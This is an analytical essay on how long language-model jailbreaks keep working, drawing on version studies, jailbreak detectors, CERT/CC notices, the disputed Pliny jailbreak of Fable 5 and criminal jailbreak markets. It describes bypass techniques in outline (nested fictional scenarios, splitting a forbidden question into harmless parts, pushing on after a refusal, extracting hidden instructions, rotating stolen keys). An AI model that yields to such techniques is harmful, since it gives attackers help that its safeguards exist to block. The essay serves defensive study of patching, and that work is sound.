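A jailbreak that fails on one version of a model can work again on a later one. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen resisted jailbreaks, plausible false answers and misleading wording in classification tasks.

The jailbreak test used three automated methods in which one language model writes prompts and revises them based on the target model's answers. This measures how easily someone can find a jailbreak for each version. It doesn't test whether an old prompt still works, so it complements the snapshot test in *Do Anything Now*.

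Newer versions did not consistently resist jailbreaks better. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted them best, but its January 2024 replacement was weaker. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 refused the most attacks from all three methods, but its April successor refused the fewest from one of them. The newest version of GPT-4o did improve on the earlier ones. The researchers think this was because jailbreaks became a prominent subject in 2024 and OpenAI worked on preventing them.

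The same November version of GPT-3.5 was by far the worst at ordinary classification. It correctly judged whether film reviews were positive or negative only 19% of the time, compared with 87% for the version before it and 74% for the January version after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may have caused the drop, although OpenAI hasn't said what those systems were. If that is right, the January version may have become easier to jailbreak because OpenAI was trying to fix the classification problem.

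Many programmers may never have used the November version. Those who requested GPT-3.5 without naming a version got the June 2023 snapshot until February 16, 2024, when OpenAI switched them to the January one. For these users, a jailbreak that worked in June 2023 probably kept working for more than three months after OpenAI released a version that stopped it, unless some other safeguard blocked it. A patch to a hosted model reaches everyone at once only if the developer applies it to every version it offers.

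*Robustness Over Time* also includes weekly tests, starting in early 2024, but they cover only classification because the researchers didn't have time to run every attack each week. These tests detected OpenAI's February switch within a week, so a weekly jailbreak test would probably have detected a patch as quickly.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models. The two kinds of attack used on all three succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

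The study also found that fixed attacks, which disguise requests in preset ways, rarely worked. Out of roughly 50,000 such attempts on each model, only 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from adaptive methods, which adjusted to the model's answers or tried to persuade it. Copying an old trick from the internet will therefore probably fail against these models, but repeatedly adapting one has a better chance of working.

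### How much does a new model inherit?

When a developer replaces a model, some jailbreaks stop working even if nobody has patched them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. For the other 89%, the result depended on the model, on chance or on both.

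The researchers also measured how often prompts that worked reliably on one model worked as reliably on another. This happened less often when the second model had a different base model, the partly trained system that a developer turns into the finished one. Changing the data used in later training made much less difference.

This suggests that an update built on the same base will inherit more of the old model's weaknesses to posted jailbreaks than a new model trained from scratch. A developer that releases frequent small updates may therefore need to patch jailbreaks one by one, whereas a developer that trains a new model eliminates some without patching them. However, the new model may also be vulnerable to prompts that failed on the old one. The study compares models in a laboratory, though, and a hosted service also has classifiers that can stay in place when the model changes.

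### How quickly do jailbreaks change?

A jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months without an update. If posted jailbreaks had quickly stopped working and people had replaced them with completely different ones, the detector would soon have become useless.

Some of that stability comes from how the researchers built their data. They sampled 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. For each day, they picked prompts at random, favoring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. The same prompt could reappear for months, even after OpenAI had patched it.

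Users could also withdraw their votes, so a falling score might show that a jailbreak had stopped working. The score is a closer measure of lifespan than the time a prompt spends online. But a vote doesn't record which version the user tried, and most people probably don't change their vote when a prompt stops working.

The drift was slow enough that the detector could keep up by retraining on its own judgements, provided it started with enough human-labelled examples. With a month of them, it did as well as a detector that got fresh human labels every week. With only a week of them, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks if it retrained weekly and 95.6% if it retrained monthly, while a detector with fresh human labels caught 99.8% on either schedule. Each detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless requests at these detection rates. Waiting longer between updates makes a weak detector worse, because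 its early mistakes affect what it learns next.

This method works poorly against entirely new techniques. The researchers tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in their data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. They therefore built a second system that, when a request gets a harmful answer, replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, but it missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the first detector did.

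The second system also makes popular jailbreaks less likely to survive. A single use might escape notice, perhaps because the user asked for something mild, but if thousands of people use the prompt, one of them will probably ask for something that sets off the check. Piet and colleagues therefore expect the system to detect a new jailbreak soon after its first use. This is the same mechanism as d × U in the formula. They didn't measure how many uses detection would take, and a developer would still have to turn the alert into a fix.

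### Attempts and days

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, May 2026) borrows a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, but it measures time in attempts rather than days. Topol sent the same harmful request to a model up to ten times and recorded the first attempt on which the model complied.

The study tested 60 requests on three small open-weight models running on a laptop. Within ten tries, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of the requests, Llama 3.2 with 10% and Qwen 3 with 7%. A figure such as "a median of two" here means two tries, perhaps a few seconds apart.

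Topol measures how long it takes for a request to first work on a model, whereas a jailbreak's lifespan runs from that point until the developer stops it. Nobody was patching Topol's models during the experiment, so even a longer version couldn't have measured how quickly a developer responds.

The study is still useful to anyone who wants to measure lifespan, because it shows how unreliable a single test can be. Phi-3 Mini held out against 57% of the requests through five tries, but only 48% through ten. Someone who tested a jailbreak once a day and stopped at the first refusal would sometimes declare it dead too early. (The AI judge in the study can also be wrong, and it disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases on a separate set of examples.)

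Survival analysis would also transfer well to posted jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks would still be working when a study ended. Leaving them out would make the average lifespan look too short, and so would treating them as patched on the last day. Survival analysis counts each of them as having lasted at least until the study ended, and it can show whether jailbreaks become more or less likely to be patched as they age.

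### When one technique works on many models

In April 2025, CERT/CC published a notice about two techniques that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One, called Inception, got the model to imagine a fictional scenario inside another one. The notice lists it as affecting eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The other worked on seven of the eight.

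CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the notice on April 25, so the first five had 50 days' warning and X had 17. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the notice includes a statement from only DeepSeek, which described the problem as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the model's architecture and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC had received no statement from the others listed and marked their status "Unknown".

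The notice therefore gives good dates for when the companies learned of the jailbreaks but none for when they fixed them. The 50 days were only the time between private notification and publication, though someone could misread them as the time to patch, much as they could the 240 days in *Do Anything Now*.

A technique that works on many models lasts as long as the slowest company takes to fix it. Suppose eight companies work independently, each takes ten days on average, and the chance of a fix stays constant over time. The last fix then comes after about 27 days on average. Until then, a person who needs only one working chatbot can switch to one that hasn't been fixed. The wait may be shorter if companies learn from each other's fixes, or much longer if one does nothing. The last model to be fixed may also be too weak to help with anything dangerous.

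A technique can keep working on a single company's models even after a patch. One researcher says the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude in 2026. If it uses the same technique as the one in CERT/CC's notice, that technique was still working many months after the notice. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so the companies may not have treated them as urgent.

### What hasn't been measured?

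No published study seems to have measured the time from posting to patch across a large number of jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* records when prompts appeared and tested them on three model versions months apart. Piet and colleagues tracked what people shared each day but did not check when each prompt stopped working. *Robustness Over Time* ran tests every week, but not on jailbreaks.

Individual cases can't make up for the lack of evidence on how long posted jailbreaks keep working. Anthropic's June 2026 fix for Fable 5, for example, came after a private report and while the model was offline.

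A proper study would collect new posts every day and test each jailbreak several times on the live services, using the current product rather than a snapshot. It would use more than one account, in case a developer had restricted the first. It would also test light rewordings alongside the original text, to measure how long the technique lasts as well as the exact wording. It should count posts that never worked separately, because including them as jailbreaks that lasted zero days would make developers look faster at blocking jailbreaks than they are.

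Infrequent testing can hide large differences in how long jailbreaks last. *Do Anything Now* describes a plan to update its collection twice a year. At that interval, a jailbreak that lasted two days and one that lasted five months could look identical. Given enough jailbreaks, daily testing would distinguish within a few weeks between a developer that takes ten days on average to fix a jailbreak (p = 0.1) and one that takes 100 (p = 0.01). After a month, about 5% of posted jailbreaks would still work in the first case and about 74% in the second.

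Developers could measure how long posted jailbreaks last more easily than outsiders could. They can search their own logs for the first use of a posted prompt, and they know when each classifier changed. Outsiders would have to send thousands of forbidden requests and, without the developer's permission, would risk being banned. A developer that gave permission would know which accounts were running the test and might respond faster than usual to the jailbreaks it saw there.

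## Do people who post jailbreaks for recognition set the pace of patching?

How quickly a developer fixes a posted jailbreak depends partly on who posts it and how much they reveal. The full text gives the developer a ready example for training a classifier. Posters who share only a screenshot, or keep their best jailbreaks private, give the developer much less to work with.

### Who posts jailbreaks, and why?

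The most detailed evidence comes from Inie, Stray and Derczynski's *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). In the two months after ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included academics, employees of Microsoft and Google, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

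Most of them did this in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, or up to a day if they planned to write an article about it. Many mentioned the social credit they got from posting. One had written a tweet that about 100,000 people saw. Another, who used to do improvised comedy, said that publishing the results and responding to people's reactions was part of the play. One hoped somebody would hire them to do it.

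Many interviewees also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. One wanted people to stop believing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the technology under control. Several doubted that offensive language, which attracted most of the press coverage, was the real danger.

The interviewees said they meant no harm, but the researchers point out that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The researchers also studied only people who shared their jailbreaks openly, which excluded hoarders.

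Finding a jailbreak to post has probably become harder since then. Each of the four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge needed most of a working week. Casual posters will therefore mostly share jailbreaks for weaker models or milder requests, and the public supply for the best-defended models will depend on a few skilled people.

### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

One of the best known of those people is Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous jailbreaker. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, he runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together. He has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and has worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards. Infobae, citing *Time* magazine, also reports that he began posting his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. He says he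 wants people to understand the risks before malicious users exploit them. His chosen name, and his habit of announcing that he has "liberated" a model, suggest that he also objects to the restrictions themselves.

On June 10, 2026, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, Pliny claimed on X that he had got past its safeguards. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. He described several approaches and said the best was to split a forbidden question into parts that looked harmless.

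Anthropic disputed the claim. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all large language models. The technique did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The company examined his examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also reviewed wider recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to generate genuinely dangerous content.

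Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny may well have found one in the broad sense, but Anthropic was counting only those that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The screenshots are weak evidence of a jailbreak of that kind.

Fable 5's design may explain why some answers came from another model. When its classifiers flag a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Pliny also listed a modified version of Opus 4.8 among his methods.

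Outsiders can't check Anthropic's review because only Anthropic has the logs, and the company had just promoted the model partly by citing its safeguards. The review could also have missed misuse that Anthropic's monitors don't recognise, such as a harmful request split into parts that each look innocent.

Other accounts of the episode soon disagreed about what had happened. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, stated as fact that the model's cyber restrictions had failed within days. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* concluded that the public record didn't show a confirmed universal jailbreak. 0DIN blamed Pliny's post for the government order that took Fable 5 offline on June 12, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traced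 the order to Amazon's report.

### The technique Pliny withheld

On July 24, Pliny said he had a universal technique that worked on all models and would be very hard or impossible to patch fully. He withheld it for a disclosure period and said he feared publishing it would lead to more bans on models. No developer or outside tester seems to have confirmed the claim publicly.

A technique that works on every model may still unblock only mild requests. Inception worked on eight companies' services, but CERT/CC rated it low in severity. A single technique that got dangerous help from every leading model would be much more serious. Davies says his team has broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but that doing so has become much harder and takes dedicated engineering. Without seeing the method, nobody can tell which kind Pliny had.

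His fear of bans also changes the incentives for posting. Before June 2026, someone who posted a jailbreak risked losing that jailbreak and perhaps their account. After the order against Fable 5, they might reasonably worry that a dramatic post would lead to everyone losing access to the model. People who jailbreak models because they dislike restrictions have a particularly strong reason to avoid that.

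Someone who announces a jailbreak without publishing the method can still gain recognition, since thousands of people can read the announcement. But unless the finder also tells the developers the method privately, the developers learn only that someone says a weakness exists.

### How could a post speed up a patch?

A post containing a complete jailbreak gives defenders a test case, and the *Rapid Response* experiments suggest that one example can be enough to block most variations of a technique.

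Developers seem to use this material. Inie and colleagues write that collections by a few prolific posters quickly became a resource for companies, which urgently needed people who could find gaps in their safeguards. One professional tester told the researchers that the tester's team had built its first set of tools by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Anthropic has made the clearest statement from a developer, saying that it pays outside firms to watch public forums for jailbreaks. Neither source gives the number of fixes that resulted.

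Posts also reach developers indirectly, through research. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), another interview study, researchers commonly said they had started testing models after seeing users get round safeguards and share the conversations online. Piet and colleagues built their detector mostly from prompts that people had posted. Such research helps developers build better defences over months, but doesn't necessarily get a particular jailbreak fixed sooner.

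Posting a screenshot of a jailbreak's output can work a little like reporting the jailbreak privately. Other users can't copy the method from a picture of the answer, but the developer may be able to search its logs for that answer and find the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's statement that some of Pliny's examples came from elsewhere suggests it did something like this.

Publicity can also raise a jailbreak's priority. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading cyber jailbreaks adds up scores for four things: how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique already public gets the full score on the last of these, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. So posting a jailbreak can raise its grade, although a higher grade doesn't guarantee a faster fix.

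However, if a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, Anthropic grades it no further and treats it as informational. By Anthropic's account, Pliny's June examples would be informational however many people saw them. His July technique could score very differently if it worked as he described, because it might cover many kinds of task and the scheme lets Anthropic raise the grade of a jailbreak that would take a long time to patch.

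Public pressure can work quickly when a fix is easy. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* on June 10, the same day as Pliny's post, that Anthropic had reversed hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". But they were complaining that the model did too little. Removing a limit takes less work than training a new classifier, and it pleases the customers who complained.

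Fixing a jailbreak often annoys customers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding, and users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. A developer that learns of a minor jailbreak may reasonably decide that the fix would do more harm than the jailbreak.

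### What can go wrong after a post?

Developers sometimes block the exact text of a posted jailbreak but not the technique behind it. Inie and colleagues describe a small community whose members constantly adapted each other's prompts. One interviewee thought it had at most a dozen active members on Twitter. After a block like that, such a group can probably produce another version within hours, and the original poster gets credit for both versions.

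People who post jailbreaks find it hard to judge what a developer has fixed. Prompt injection overrides a system's instructions by adding new ones to the text it reads. One interviewee, having heard that the classic version didn't seem to work on Anthropic's model, was surprised that the technique might have lasted only from early to late 2022. But one version failing against one model is weak evidence about the technique as a whole, and another interviewee called the problem currently unfixable.

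A developer may also never see the post. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a person using the name Trim, who posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026 with six techniques for getting past Claude's safeguards. By June 21 he was using the forum to advertise a tool that scans websites for security holes, with the jailbreaks built in. If his advertising was accurate, some of the techniques kept working for at least 82 days after he posted them, but the tool also includes 14 ordinary scanning programs that don't need a jailbreak.

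Trim also said he had based one of the tool's prompts on a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Researchers at Cato Networks, the security company that studied his posts, argue that knowing the exact instructions helps attackers work around each of them. Anthropic doesn't count such leaks as a cyber risk. Either way, people who post for recognition can give material to others with different motives.

### Which fixes followed a public post?

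Timing alone can't show that a post caused a fix. A developer that patches a jailbreak two days after it appears online may have received a private report a month earlier. A developer may also patch a posted jailbreak because its monitoring detected thousands of people using it.

In the closure-rate example of a public post with 5,000 uses a day, the developer finding the post adds 0.2 to the rate, and its monitors noticing the extra use adds 0.5. About 70% of the fixes would therefore come from monitoring, even though nearly all of them would happen because of the post. The inputs are guesses, but a developer that recorded only how it discovered each jailbreak would underestimate the influence of posting.

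The public record contains few changes whose cause is reasonably clear.

| Change | What seems to have prompted it | Role of public posts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | OpenAI didn't say, but it blocked the text of well-known jailbreaks | Probably large, though months after many of the posts |
| Companies' changes after CERT/CC's 2025 warnings | Private notification | None known |
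| New Fable 5 classifier, July 2026 | Amazon's report, then the government order | None known |
| Fall in known jailbreaks that work, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | A new model with stronger safeguards | Unclear |

The GPT-3.5 safeguard is the best evidence that posts lead to patches. It seemed to detect the text of posted jailbreaks, so OpenAI probably built it from those prompts or very similar ones. But many of the prompts had already been public for months, so OpenAI apparently used the posts for a broad update instead of patching each jailbreak as it appeared.

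The last row comes from 0DIN, which reports that 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the government order interrupted the testing. Even so, the drop from 91 to 11 in one release suggests that scheduled model launches stop many jailbreaks from working at once, including some that nobody had posted. 0DIN's figures don't show whether Anthropic had already seen any of them.

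Davies's team is another private source of fixes. It has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers for two years, including OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The team can give a developer a complete working jailbreak, which is more useful than a screenshot on X.

The confidentiality agreements make fixes that follow bounties especially hard to see, while anyone can compare the date of a post with a change in the model. The public record should therefore exaggerate the influence of posts. Yet it has only one change that posts probably drove, from a period when safeguards were much weaker. Posters seem to influence what developers train against more than how quickly developers act. That could be wrong if developers quietly fix many posted jailbreaks within days, which only the developers could confirm from their own records.

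### What can a poster afford to lose?

Posting a jailbreak makes it more likely to stop working, so people who depend on one have a reason to keep it private. Those who post can probably do without the jailbreaks they share, perhaps because they have others, can easily find more, or never needed the forbidden help. The researchers' "fun" interviewees are an example, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a funny story loses nothing if the jailbreak later stops working.

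This makes posted jailbreaks an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 jailbreaks. Once public, the 80 weak ones take a developer 5 days each to fix, and the 20 strong ones take 60 days each. If finders post half the weak ones and a tenth of the strong ones, 40 weak jailbreaks and 2 strong ones become public. Developers fix these in about 8 days on average, but the average for all 100 would be 16 days. Almost a third of the jailbreaks that stay private are strong, compared with about one in twenty of those posted. Developers could therefore fix posted jailbreaks quickly without being nearly as good at fixing the ones that remain hidden.

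Pliny's behavior in 2026 fits this pattern. In June he posted examples that Anthropic considered harmless, and in July he withheld the technique he described as far more powerful. He gave a different reason for withholding it, the risk of bans, and may have meant it. Either way, the stronger jailbreak would stay out of public collections.

Someone who mainly wants recognition, by contrast, might post their best work immediately. A clever jailbreak for a new flagship model attracts more attention than an old trick, and a poster who waits may lose the credit to someone else. Trim gave away techniques in a free tutorial, possibly to show buyers what he could do, and later sold them as part of a product. He also recommended several other models for cases where Claude refused, so he could do without any one of them.

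The selection effect weakens the case for publishing. Posted jailbreaks are probably less similar to the ones a secret ring keeps than a random sample would be, so patching them is less likely to stop the ring's. This matters less if the patches also block unrelated techniques. But a ring whose jailbreak still works after several waves of public posting and patching has some evidence that its jailbreak differs from the posted ones.

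## How long do jailbreaks last when they are kept secret or sold?

In the closure-rate formula, a secret jailbreak lasts longer by assumption, because the developer has no post to respond to. In the worked example, the ring's jailbreak lasted 67 days and the posted one 1.4 days. Testing this on real jailbreaks would require the dates on which a private jailbreak first and last worked, the same dates for a posted jailbreak on the same model, and evidence that the private one had stayed private.

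Nobody seems to have published all of that for even one jailbreak. Most of the evidence is about sellers, who advertise, and users whom developers caught. It is a poor guide to careful hoarders, who don't advertise and may never get caught.

### What did criminals sell in 2023?

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough study of the market, covers its first year. It reports 25 adverts for 14 services that used language models to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites, found among 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums. It also reports 198 free chatbots of the same kind on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people can build a chatbot on top of another company's model.

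The services cost between $5 and $199, while one ordinary piece of malware on the same forums cost $399. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. They got two as free samples and bought seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the researchers' money and sent nothing.

By March 2024, four of the nine services were still running. Three had failed because OpenAI retired the old models behind them on January 4, 2024, and two because their websites had closed. The researchers didn't attribute any of the five failures to a patch.

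Two of the survivors, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, provide the study's closest measure of how long a jailbreak lasts. Both relied on jailbreak prompts and went on sale in April 2023. When the researchers sent them requests for malware that September and October, 29% of CodeGPT's answers and 11% of MakerGPT's contained code that compiled. If the sellers hadn't changed the prompts, both had worked, unreliably, for about five months. A later check in March 2024 established only that the services were "operational or accessible", which is weaker evidence that the jailbreaks still worked.

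The sold prompts lasted five months, but they didn't clearly outlast the free ones that people posted openly. In *Do Anything Now*, the largest families of public prompts worked almost as often on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version.

Paid jailbreaks may not have been very different from free ones. EscapeGPT, which charged $64.98 a month, seems to have used a prompt much like one on the website JailbreakChat. Researchers found that public prompts could produce malicious content very similar to what the paid services produced. Some buyers were probably paying for convenience, so their payments are poor evidence that anyone had kept a jailbreak secret.

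Most of the free chatbots also stayed available after they were reported. Lin and colleagues reported them to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe that November. When the researchers checked again, about 86% of those on FlowGPT and 70% of those on Poe were still available, but they didn't say whether these chatbots could still produce malware.

### Services that need no jailbreak

Some criminal services run on models that don't refuse requests, which Lin and colleagues call uncensored. Their sample included FreedomGPT, which ran on a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Such a service can run for years, but that isn't evidence of how long a jailbreak lasts.

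The two kinds of service are easy to mix up, as happened with WormGPT. According to Rapid7, a security company, its creator shut the original down in August 2023 after pressure from the police and the press, and copycats have used the name ever since. Lin and colleagues traced payments to its cryptocurrency addresses until September 12, so the business may have continued for a few weeks after the announcement. The Russian newspaper article *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (Ведомости, 2026) reports that in 2026, researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined a service called WormGPT and found Mistral-7B inside, a small open-weight model that anyone can download for free. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid subscriptions.

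Luciferus, which appeared on the Exploit forum in August 2026, is probably similar. Its seller claims to have built the model himself, but researchers at the security company Sophos think, with low confidence, that it is based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. When the researchers asked for a remote-access trojan, the model on the cheapest subscription wrote one, although they didn't run the code. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) explains that such a model has a commercial advantage because a patch can disable a jailbroken Claude but can't reach a model with no safeguards on the seller's own computers.

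That is an observer's reasoning, and the article includes no measurements of how long jailbreaks last. But sellers seem to be reaching the same conclusion. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), talk of jailbreaking grew by about three quarters and was still the biggest topic, while mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, especially among skilled users.

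If a private jailbreak of a leading model reliably lasted for months, skilled criminals would have less reason to switch to open-weight models. Their switching isn't conclusive evidence that jailbreaks fail sooner, because open-weight models have other attractions. One reseller offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $1.12 from the official service, and running a model on a rented server leaves no logs for its developer to read. Switching also has a drawback, since removing a model's restrictions doesn't make it more intelligent, as one analyst told Ведомости.

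### Jailbreaks for sale in 2025 and 2026

People still sell jailbreaks for hosted models. By the end of September 2025, the security company Group-IB had counted 251 dark web forum posts that year requesting jailbreaks or offering them for sale, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace described an emerging market in "jailbreak-as-a-service" to Greig, in *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*. Research described in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* suggests that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram.

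These counts measure demand and advertising. An advert can stay up long after the product has failed, and some products never worked. Stevens found a forum post still advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023 (*New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*). The prompt is still online, but the post doesn't show that it works on any current model.

Kriminal, a service on the open web, resells Claude, Grok and other commercial models with a standing instruction meant to switch off their safeguards. SC Media's *Kriminal AI service bypasses guardrails by renting legitimate AI models* reports that it is hard to shut down because it buys each part from a different supplier, and each supplier sees only its own part. A service like that could survive many patches, because the seller can send customers to Grok if Claude starts refusing. An outsider therefore couldn't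 tell from its survival how long any one jailbreak lasted.

The best clue about timing comes from Group-IB's account of BRUTUS, a subscription to jailbreak templates for several leading models. The seller released a second version with new methods weeks after someone flagged the service, so subscribers were apparently paying for a supply of replacements. That fits a market in which individual jailbreaks often fail within weeks, although the seller may also have released the update because customers like updates.

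In June 2026, ZeroFox's *Flash Report* described offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on a Telegram channel, but some forum users don't try to keep their methods secret. A member of the forum ReHub, posting about Fable 5 the day after its release, claimed to have got past restrictions on security topics and, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), shared the complete jailbreak file and instructions with everyone. Trim gave away his techniques too, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also offered free access keys for his later product to its first 50 testers. Sharing a working method with an entire forum makes it harder to keep, so these people either expected it to fail soon or cared more about their reputations.

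### How long did caught users last?

Developers know when they ban an account and can look up when its misuse began. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and gives durations for some of them.

| Who | How long the misuse lasted | How they got round the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | About three weeks on one stolen key | Used the account of a company they had hacked |
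| A French-speaking hacktivist | A month | Used only stolen keys, rotating between them |
| A bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve | Several weeks | Hid their location and used older, weaker models |
| A Russia-based team building attack drones | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest | Hid their location and split the work between sessions |

An API key is a password-like code that lets a customer's software use the model. Misuse through a customer's key looks like the customer's normal activity, and the customer pays the bill. This gets round account bans, but the model still has its refusal training. The hacktivist used Claude to attack 42 organisations and got inside at least 14, so the model evidently helped. Anthropic doesn't say whether that took a jailbreak or whether the requests looked like legitimate security work.

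The bird flu case involved little or no jailbreaking. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

All four cases ended with an account ban. Anthropic says it also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, but it doesn't name a jailbreak that stopped working after a certain date. The durations don't show how long the jailbreaks worked, because a technique may have worked before the person started using it and may still work for others after the ban.

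Splitting a harmful task into small pieces over several sessions is one technique in the report that clearly doesn't depend on a single account. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with one member. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when he split up the work. The drone team and several other weapons developers also split up their work, and Pliny publicly recommended a similar approach in June 2026. The technique is widely known and still partly works, so publicity alone doesn't end a technique that is hard to patch.

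Bans don't always last either. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days. He later changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption.

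Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were unusual. Someone it banned after an hour wouldn't make an interesting case study, and someone it never noticed couldn't be included. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The dates of first misuse and ban for each account would be far more informative than these four cases, though they would still measure how long accounts last rather than how long jailbreaks work.

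### What do the finders say?

Bounty hunters who report a jailbreak could also say how long they had been using it. Bounty programmes don't seem to have published these figures, perhaps because a hunter who admits to months of private use might lose the payment.

The closest evidence is 0DIN's private catalogue of jailbreaks, some of which still worked after the change from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. But 0DIN doesn't say when each one first worked, and some may have been shared with Anthropic.

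Some jailbreakers believe that secrecy makes jailbreaks last longer, such as the Discord users in *Do Anything Now* who wanted prompts kept off public platforms, but they aren't well placed to know. Someone who shares a prompt and sees it fail a week later will naturally blame the sharing. However, a new model version might have broken the prompt anyway, or the model might have refused by chance and would comply on the next try. To find out, they would need to keep a similar prompt private and test both for several weeks, and nobody reports having done that.

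### What ends a secret?

Using a secret jailbreak can expose it, as the term d × U in the formula assumes, but the clue can come from outside the chatbot's logs. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers were contacting victims. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes malware developers who posted evidence of their activities on Telegram, which helped OpenAI link them to Russian-speaking criminal groups. A private group called All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation. People who do more damage attract more outside attention, so the chance of exposure per use is probably higher for a gang that robs thousands of people than for a hoarder who works quietly on one project.

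Buyers and customers can also leak a secret. Lin and colleagues studied 198 free chatbots, 55 of which hid their instructions. They recovered the instructions of 54 of those by asking the chatbots to repeat them. A seller who offers access to a jailbroken chatbot without handing over the prompt may therefore still reveal it. Many buyers are also researchers. Lin and colleagues published the 182 jailbreak prompts they collected and told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their findings.

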